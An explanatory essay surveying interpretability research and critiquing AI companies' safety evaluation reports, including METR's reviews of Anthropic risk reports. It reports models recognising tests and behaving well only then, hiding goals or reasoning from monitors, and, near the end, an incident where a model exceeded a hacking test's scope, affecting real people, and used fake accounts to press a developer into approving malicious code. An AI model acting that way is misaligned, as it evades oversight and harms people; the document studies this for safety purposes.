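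Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a set of tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one group of tests, the researchers knew a fact about a text's author, such as their native language, that the model could not reliably state when asked. They checked whether someone could work out the fact from the autoencoder's descriptions. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen itself answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had registered but could not reliably report.

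Every score improved during the first 100 steps of training. By step 500, the reconstructions had improved further, but the scores for identifying a book's historical period and for revealing mathematical reasoning had fallen, so an auditor who chose the version with the highest variance explained would have had a worse tool for those two tasks.

Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a description might omit a piece of information. The information may not be in the activation. It may be there but contribute too little to the reconstruction for training to reward mentioning it. Or training may reward mentioning it, but the tool may not have learned to do so yet. A reader can't tell from the description which reason applies, so if a description of a model's activity doesn't mention deception, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the tool may have missed it.

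They also tried to cover long transcripts with less computation by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. This worked better for detecting that a model had made something up, because signs of the invention were present throughout the passage. But it worked worse for detecting a secret word the model was trying to hide, because the word was mostly detectable at one point in the response. So a tool that covers more of a transcript can be more likely to miss something brief.

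Their tests will need replacing as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 can already work out much of the hidden information from the text alone, so the descriptions have little to add.

### Counting neurons instead

Two large AI companies no longer make a full explanation of a network their main goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that his team at Google DeepMind was turning from ambitious reverse engineering to work that it could test on current models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. For teams with these priorities, testing whether a tool catches a particular problem is more useful than estimating how much of the network they have explained.

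*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about understanding whole networks. Cammarata thinks researchers were wrong to give up on neurons and start extracting features. In an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata believes researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

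If this is right, coverage could be measured against a known total, the number of neurons in the network. But the essay is informal, and its claim is a working hypothesis that conflicts with earlier evidence. Templeton and colleagues compared random samples of neurons and features from Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret. Someone would also have to decide what counts as understanding a neuron, and describing every neuron would still not explain how they work together.

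## What happened to claims that a network had been fully interpreted?

The strongest claim of a full explanation concerns a network small enough for anyone to check every answer it gives. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm small networks learn for adding two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. The task has only 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. They trained their main network on 30 percent of them, and it learned to answer the rest.

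### Adding with a clock

The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. For a number *a* it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. It then combines the values for *a* and *b* using a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

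and a similar one for the sine. This amounts to turning the hand of the clock by *a* and then by *b*. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

One circle is not enough in practice. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. The main network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

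The researchers tested this explanation in several ways. Activations throughout the network rose and fell in waves at the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five score formulas accounted for about 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's answers much worse, but removing all other frequencies improved them, so those other frequencies were apparently noise.

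The explanation also accounted for grokking, in which networks like this one memorise their training examples first and only much later, quite suddenly, start to answer new questions correctly. Nanda and colleagues measured how far the network relied on its five frequencies during training. They found that it had been building the algorithm gradually, well before its answers to new questions improved, so test scores alone would not have revealed the process.

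Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks sometimes add in a different way. The paper calls the method described above "the Clock" and the new one "the Pizza". A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of turning by one and then the other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both equal 4, but the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 8 o'clock. The network therefore has to treat opposite slices of the circle as the same answer. 5 + 11 also equals 4, but those two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and gives no information. The network needs its other circles for such cases.

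Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test. In a Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks with fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza. Small changes in the settings or the random starting values could also change which method a network learned, and some networks ran several methods in parallel. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that small networks in general add by the Clock, though these results don't show that Nanda and colleagues were wrong about their own network.

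Both explanations also skipped a step. They described what went into the network's middle layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Let *x* be the direction of the midpoint, *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It outputs cos(*x* − φ) when that is positive and zero otherwise, and its output counts towards answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* − 2φ). If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral over the whole circle:

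∫ max(0, cos(*x* − φ)) cos(*wc* − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2*x* − *wc*)

Since 2*x* is *w*(*a* + *b*), the right-hand side is two-thirds of the Clock's score. Moving *x* to the opposite side of the circle adds a full turn to 2*x*, so 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock give the same answer. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. Nearly two years after the first claim of a full explanation, researchers were still explaining one of the main parts of these networks.

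Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed testing whether an explanation is complete by using it to prove how well the network performs. Running a small network on every input already proves its accuracy, but this is slow and doesn't explain how the network works. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible by removing the need for most of this checking. If the explanation omits something important, the shorter proof has to cover the worst case for the missing part and can guarantee only a low accuracy.

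Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 tiny networks that pick the largest of several numbers. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the many small, patternless ways a network's parameters deviate from any neat explanation. These deviations may largely cancel out when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

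Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set of things that can be combined in pairs according to a few rules. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks handle all groups in the same general way. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. On this account, the network turns *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method is the Clock.

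In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had completely reverse engineered networks that combine rearrangements of five or six objects, and they disputed the earlier explanation. If one rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, then together they move the first object to place 2, whatever happens to the others. In their account, the neurons track facts of this kind, and the network combines enough of them to leave only one possible answer. The cosets in the title are sets such as all the rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 4.

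The two accounts are hard to tell apart because "the object in place 1 goes to place 4" is also an entry in one of the matrices that can represent a rearrangement. A neuron that tracks this fact therefore looks much like one that tracks part of a matrix.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier groups had missed, and turned their own description into a proof of the kind Gross and colleagues had asked for. For rearrangements of five objects, checking the proof was about three times as fast as testing a network on all 14,400 pairs. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

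Two groups had offered explanations of these networks, and one called its own complete, but neither explanation was good enough to prove anything useful about the networks' accuracy. A better explanation worked for 45 percent of the networks, on a task that a computer can check in full within seconds. Some of the other networks may have had the same structure but too much noise for the proof to work. The 45 percent figure is still more informative than the word "completely", because it is a share of a stated total and is based on a test that a network can fail.

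### "Mapping the Mind"

Papers on large models have claimed far less than full interpretation, but the announcements that came with them have not always been so modest. In May 2024 Anthropic announced Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet under the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. It called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" and said it had identified how the model represents millions of concepts.

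Anthropic also described the limits in the announcement, mostly near the end. It wrote that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, that finding the rest would cost too much, and that knowing which concepts a model represents does not explain how the model uses them. A reader who got that far would have had a fair idea of the work, but would not have seen the figures in the paper, such as that no features were found for about 40 percent of London's boroughs.

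The "millions of concepts" deserve more suspicion. The millions are features, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that there were too many to inspect exhaustively. Nobody had checked whether most of them stood for concepts. Even the famous ones may have misleading names. The research team named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge appears in the passages that activate it most strongly. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and warns that such names could give "a false sense of security".

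The evidence that the feature affected the model was better. When researchers amplified the feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. This shows the effect of a very strong activation, but not what the feature does at the weak levels at which it is usually active.

The paper and the announcement differ most on safety. Templeton and colleagues called it "one hope" that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. They said this would require knowing that the analysis still holds for unfamiliar inputs. They also said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the techniques "can provide" such a test, although further down it said it still had to show that the features could improve safety.

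Reporters differed in how much of the model they described as mapped. Axios headlined its 2024 article *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain*, but referred only to "portions" of the mind in the first sentence. VentureBeat described the research as very early and limited, and compared the millions of features found with billions in the largest models. This comparison gave a much better sense of proportion, but the paper contains no estimate of the total number of features.

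Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) announced the work on attribution graphs. Its title is as bold as the previous year's, but Anthropic stated the limits sooner, admitting in the opening paragraph that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Eric Ho runs Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, co-host Roelof Botha told Ho that interpretability sounded parallel to the Human Genome Project. Ho agreed, saying, "We think about that analogy a lot." Botha meant that geneticists had first read DNA and then learned to edit it, and that Goodfire hoped to do the same with neural networks, but neither man mentioned drafts or gaps.

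Later, the other host, Sonya Huang, asked whether researchers hadn't already mapped the mind of a network, now that they could separate the concepts mixed together in its neurons. Ho called it "a partial mapping" and said the technique had many flaws. He had said earlier that researchers could explain "some percentage of the network" by reconstructing it, and then work on raising the percentage. He gave no figure, and the usual one, the variance explained, does not measure understanding. The Human Genome Project did give a percentage when it announced its partial map in 2000.

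At the end of the episode, Huang asked when people would confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a network. Ho thought the answer might require a new idea of what the basic units are, then told her to hold him to his forecast that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". Huang's introduction to the episode presented this as a bold prediction that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". Her version is not much stronger than his, but it leaves out his doubt about the features and circuits that researchers were then looking for.

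Ho was more careful in writing. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he said that the timeline was uncertain, that success was not guaranteed, and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can eventually explain. He was optimistic partly because few people had tried, fewer than 150 full-time researchers by his guess, and because they have complete access to a network's insides, while biologists lack such access to what they study. These are good reasons to expect progress, but not to expect success by 2028 or any other particular year.

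Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wanted something like a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Recent results had convinced him that the field was on the right track, and he expected that within five to ten years a scan would be good enough to diagnose even very advanced models. He set Anthropic the smaller goal for 2027 of reliably detecting most problems in a model.

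Finding most of a model's problems does not require anyone to understand the whole network. But "most" is as hard to measure as "partial", because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Anthropic could plant problems in a test model and measure what percentage its researchers find, but the result would cover only the types of problem that somebody had thought to plant.

### The turn to practical work

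Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had meanwhile tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes their attempt to detect users with harmful intentions, including users who disguised their requests in ways absent from the detector's training data. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe, one of the simplest tools in the field, did better. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap. The team stopped prioritising sparse autoencoders, although it still found them useful for some tasks, such as spotting faults in a dataset.

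Templeton and colleagues had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. When they built simple directions from the same few examples they had used to find features, they could not interpret any of the directions, and most did not change the model's behaviour as expected. The two results are compatible because a probe built from many labelled examples has a large advantage over one built from a few.

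A probe also finds only what someone chose to look for. In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues told Claude to forget a word, which a model of this type can't do, and Claude claimed that it had. Among the active features, they noticed one for inner conflict. When they amplified it, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. They might never have thought to build a probe for inner conflict.

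*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the DeepMind team's turn away from complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who led the team and the 2023 work on modular addition, wrote it with seven colleagues, including Bilal Chughtai, the first author of the disputed account of group multiplication. They wanted to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, work where they had an advantage over other researchers, and measure progress by results.

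In a talk that week, Nanda described how Anthropic researchers wanted to study how Claude Sonnet's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. If a crude tool is enough, a full explanation takes more work to get the same result. This argument is strong for problems that researchers can already state and test, but weaker for problems nobody has noticed, because no test for them exists yet.

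A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now gives more priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but much of Lindsey's argument is that near-term safety work has become more urgent. Newer models need to write out less of their reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers need to understand why, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

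In December 2026, Lindsey reported more success with tools that translate activations into text, like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. Anthropic was building monitors on such tools and running them on models in use, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's deadline was then between one and thirteen months away, depending on how one reads "by 2027", and by Lindsey's account Anthropic had not yet met the goal.

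### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Some researchers think the field has given up too early. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the pragmatists, argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on, especially when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one that is only pretending to be honest may give identical answers in every test. It adds that future systems may differ greatly from present ones, so a deeper understanding is more likely to remain useful than a tool tuned to today's models.

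In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all their connections set to zero. The circuits that performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right type of quotation mark, were then small enough for a person to follow completely. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. The method also produces new models that are easier to understand, rather than explaining the ones people already use.

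Goodfire has made the most ambitious recent claim, that ordinary neurons are understandable after all. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He warns that the figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. He thinks a single score isn't very important, but included one because early readers felt lost without it.

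In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in its expert layers (the parts it uses selectively) each time the model ran. The loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call a modest effect. If a tenfold cut in training compute raises a model's loss by 9 percent, a 2.9 percent rise is like cutting the compute by slightly more than half, so the weak activations are not all noise.

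AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. It was right 95 percent of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which usually has nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace it with activity simulated from its description. For strong activity, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. Using only the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, because a merely plausible description would be unlikely to produce such text. But Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do respond to unrelated things, which Cammarata's title, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, does not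 suggest.

Replying on the forum LessWrong, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but returns to why people first wanted interpretability. Models do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations, and researchers hoped to explain and even predict this behaviour. A description that works on ordinary text may not hold in exactly those situations. The commenter adds that nobody outside the large companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' unpublished designs, but thinks some transfer is likely.

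### How much do the papers themselves overstate?

Research papers about tiny networks used the words "fully" and "completely", so overstatement is not limited to publicity. Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for their algorithm, but they applied "fully" to a network that included a layer whose workings they had not explained. Stander and colleagues called an explanation complete even though it was not enough to prove anything useful about a network's accuracy. Other researchers could find both problems because the networks were small and easy to retrain.

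With large models, most of the exaggeration came after the paper. Templeton and colleagues listed their limits at length, but Anthropic then used "Mapping the Mind" in a title and left the limits to the end. The Axios headline omitted them, and Ho's forecast was bolder in conversation than in print. The companies also have money at stake. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Even so, the qualifications usually appeared elsewhere in the same text or conversation.

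Comparing a paper with its publicity can't reveal an error that the researchers missed. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses in its brain. The analysis of a scan tests thousands of small volumes separately. With 50,000 tests and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in each, about 50 volumes will seem to respond even in a dead fish. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for these false alarms.

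Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its main methods, including sparse autoencoders and some experiments that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Searching millions of features for the most convincing ones carries a similar risk to searching thousands of volumes in a scan. A simple precaution is to apply the same method to an untrained network and publish that score too. If the untrained network scores nearly as high, the explanation probably reflects the method more than anything the trained network has learned.

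## How well do AI companies' reports support what they say about safety evaluations?

Most of the exaggeration about interpreting large models came after the research paper, in titles, headlines and interviews. With safety evaluations, the weak inference is more often in the company's own report, from a test score to a claim about what the model can't or won't do.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose a company wants to show that its model can't help someone break into a computer network. It would rather not let the model attack a real one, so it picks a task that anyone with the dangerous ability could do. If the model fails, the company concludes that it lacks the ability. This is called a rule-out evaluation. A pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a real attack may be much harder than the task. But once models routinely pass, the company can no longer use the task to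 rule out the ability.

A model's failure on a dangerous task is little evidence that it is safe if the testers gave it poor tools, or allowed it one attempt where a criminal would make fifty. The company also has to state what score would have counted as a pass, preferably before it sees the result. The task has to require the same skills as causing the harm. For example, a model might do badly on a multiple-choice quiz about viruses and still be able to talk a novice through a laboratory procedure.

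A model that recognises a behavioural test may behave well only while the test lasts. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has some bad tendency, and its tests would catch nine in ten such models and never flag a good one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2 percent (0.02 divided by 0.82). If bad models often recognise the tests, so that the company would catch only half of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 11 percent. If they always recognise the tests and behave well, it stays at 20 percent. A pass looks the same in all three cases, so the company has to know how often its tests would catch a bad model, but it has few bad models on which to measure this.

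### What the 2025 reports left out

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman compared what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic concluded about their models with the results they published. His main complaint is that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them over its threshold for high risk. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Its model o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and on the other three, OpenAI's models matched or beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons for placing o3 below the threshold, but it didn't give them or say what result would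 have put o3 above it.

Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages of making a weapon. A model that helped most of the time would fit that description. The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to make its claim of safety plausible, but it didn't state a threshold for either risk.

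Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its "thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. It also pointed out several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous itself. For hacking, Anthropic named two groups of tests as its key indicators. On one of them, a set of three simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 showed "generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

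Stein-Perlman also gives examples of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had previously got a score of 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap, but it didn't say what else might.

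When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 percent to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that its model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion.

The number of attempts matters a great deal too. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

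1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving the task within ten tries. Anthropic once planned to count one success in ten as a pass, on the grounds that someone could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave its models only one attempt at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did. DeepMind started out the same way and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72.

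Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says nobody can do a systematic analysis from public information. The models are also long out of date. But companies could easily have addressed the main complaint, since they can say what result would change their minds without running extra tests. Fifteen months later, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still complained that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

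### What METR saw behind the scenes

METR has had much better access to the evidence than Stein-Perlman. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions of their own that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and internal evidence about how well Opus 4 could work alone.

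METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that is marked down for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview when it published.

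METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was about bad intentions that the model might never write down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that simple reasoning about a bad goal could be "instinctual", so the model might do a lot of it without this being obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR also thought the model might have learned to recognise tests without any written reasoning, and that Anthropic was too confident that this hadn't distorted its results. Auditors had found a flaw that researchers deliberately trained into another model, but this didn't impress METR very much because the resulting behaviour was common and easy to trigger. These problems didn't worry METR much because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

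A few months later, METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, this time about Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but it had more objections to the argument. METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims, and the totals are as follows.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| "Agree" | 14 | 9 |
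| "Mostly agree" | 2 | 5 |
| "Uncertain" | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 | 8 |

Part of the decline may come from a difference in procedure. By October 2025 Anthropic had already revised its report in response to METR. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues, and the final version listed three. By contrast, the grades for Opus 4.6 apply to the report as METR first received it.

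Anthropic wrote that its assessment "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6. METR agreed with that claim, since it describes the results of a search. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's second claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Readers need this second claim to conclude that the model has no such goals, just as a biologist who can't find a gene in a draft genome needs to know that it isn't in a gap before concluding that it is absent.

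METR also objected to how Anthropic had estimated the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do alone. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use without a major incident is reasonable evidence, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

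Anthropic privately gave METR the kind of figure a genome project might report. Its automated scan of the model's training environments, meant to find any that might reward seeking power, had failed on 4 percent of them. People then did a basic check of those environments and found that they didn't seem more worrying than the rest. Reporting the size of a gap and how it was partly addressed is more useful to a reader than another "very unlikely".

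METR was harsher about a separate argument from the same winter. Anthropic had claimed that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of 15 July. One of the eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend, is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller, more weakly worded claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its tests of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given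 its experiments with deliberately bad training and, separately, given the training the current models received.

The four moderate arguments could add up to a strong one if they were independent, but they probably aren't. Anthropic had relied on similar tests to judge its earlier models, so if models recognise the tests, at least two of the arguments get weaker together. Anthropic does list among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also points to a passage about training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which thezvi says happened "quite a lot". METR had raised the same worry a year earlier.

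Another of the eight claims, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means roughly that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. This is the closest the report comes to a claim about coverage, but the total number of ways things could go wrong is unknown.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Both can be true because METR based its agreement mainly on what the models couldn't yet do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, whatever its goals are. But this reasoning stops applying as models become more capable, and METR was not confident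 that the report's methods would detect a higher risk when it came.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the sample data and interviews that METR had in 2025. With more access, they might have dropped some of their objections. They might also have found more, since the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

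Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The first results came out in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Even with a stated threshold, people can read the same evidence differently and disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous report, so a reader comparing the two reports would need to know which version applied to each, as with the Earth BioGenome Project's standards.

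### What METR could and couldn't publish

Readers of these reviews have to trust METR about evidence that only METR has seen, and METR explains how much trust is needed. In 2025 it reported that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and that the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. It said it could not verify the computing estimates directly. For Opus 4.6, five passages were redacted, which did not greatly affect METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a general statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted.

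METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can't use this list of known gaps to check the conclusions, but they can see how much of the support is missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

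Most evaluators disclose less than this. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out matters such as conflicts of interest and how much access the evaluators had.

METR also discloses how much control a company had over METR's text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October 2026 review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card in September 2026, METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

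In that system card, METR (2026) calls its work a "preliminary assessment" of the model's ability to do AI research. METR based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days of access to the model and ran only a few tests of its own. It didn't run the 212 benchmarks, so a summary that mentioned only those would make the assessment sound more thorough than it was. The number of benchmarks is also closer to read depth than to coverage, because many of them could measure much the same thing.

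### When a model recognises the test

There is now evidence that models recognise tests. Text descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal activity suggested that it sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing this down, so a company that searches only the written reasoning would underestimate how often this happens.

It is harder to say how much the recognition changes a model's behaviour. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real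 developer to approve malicious code.

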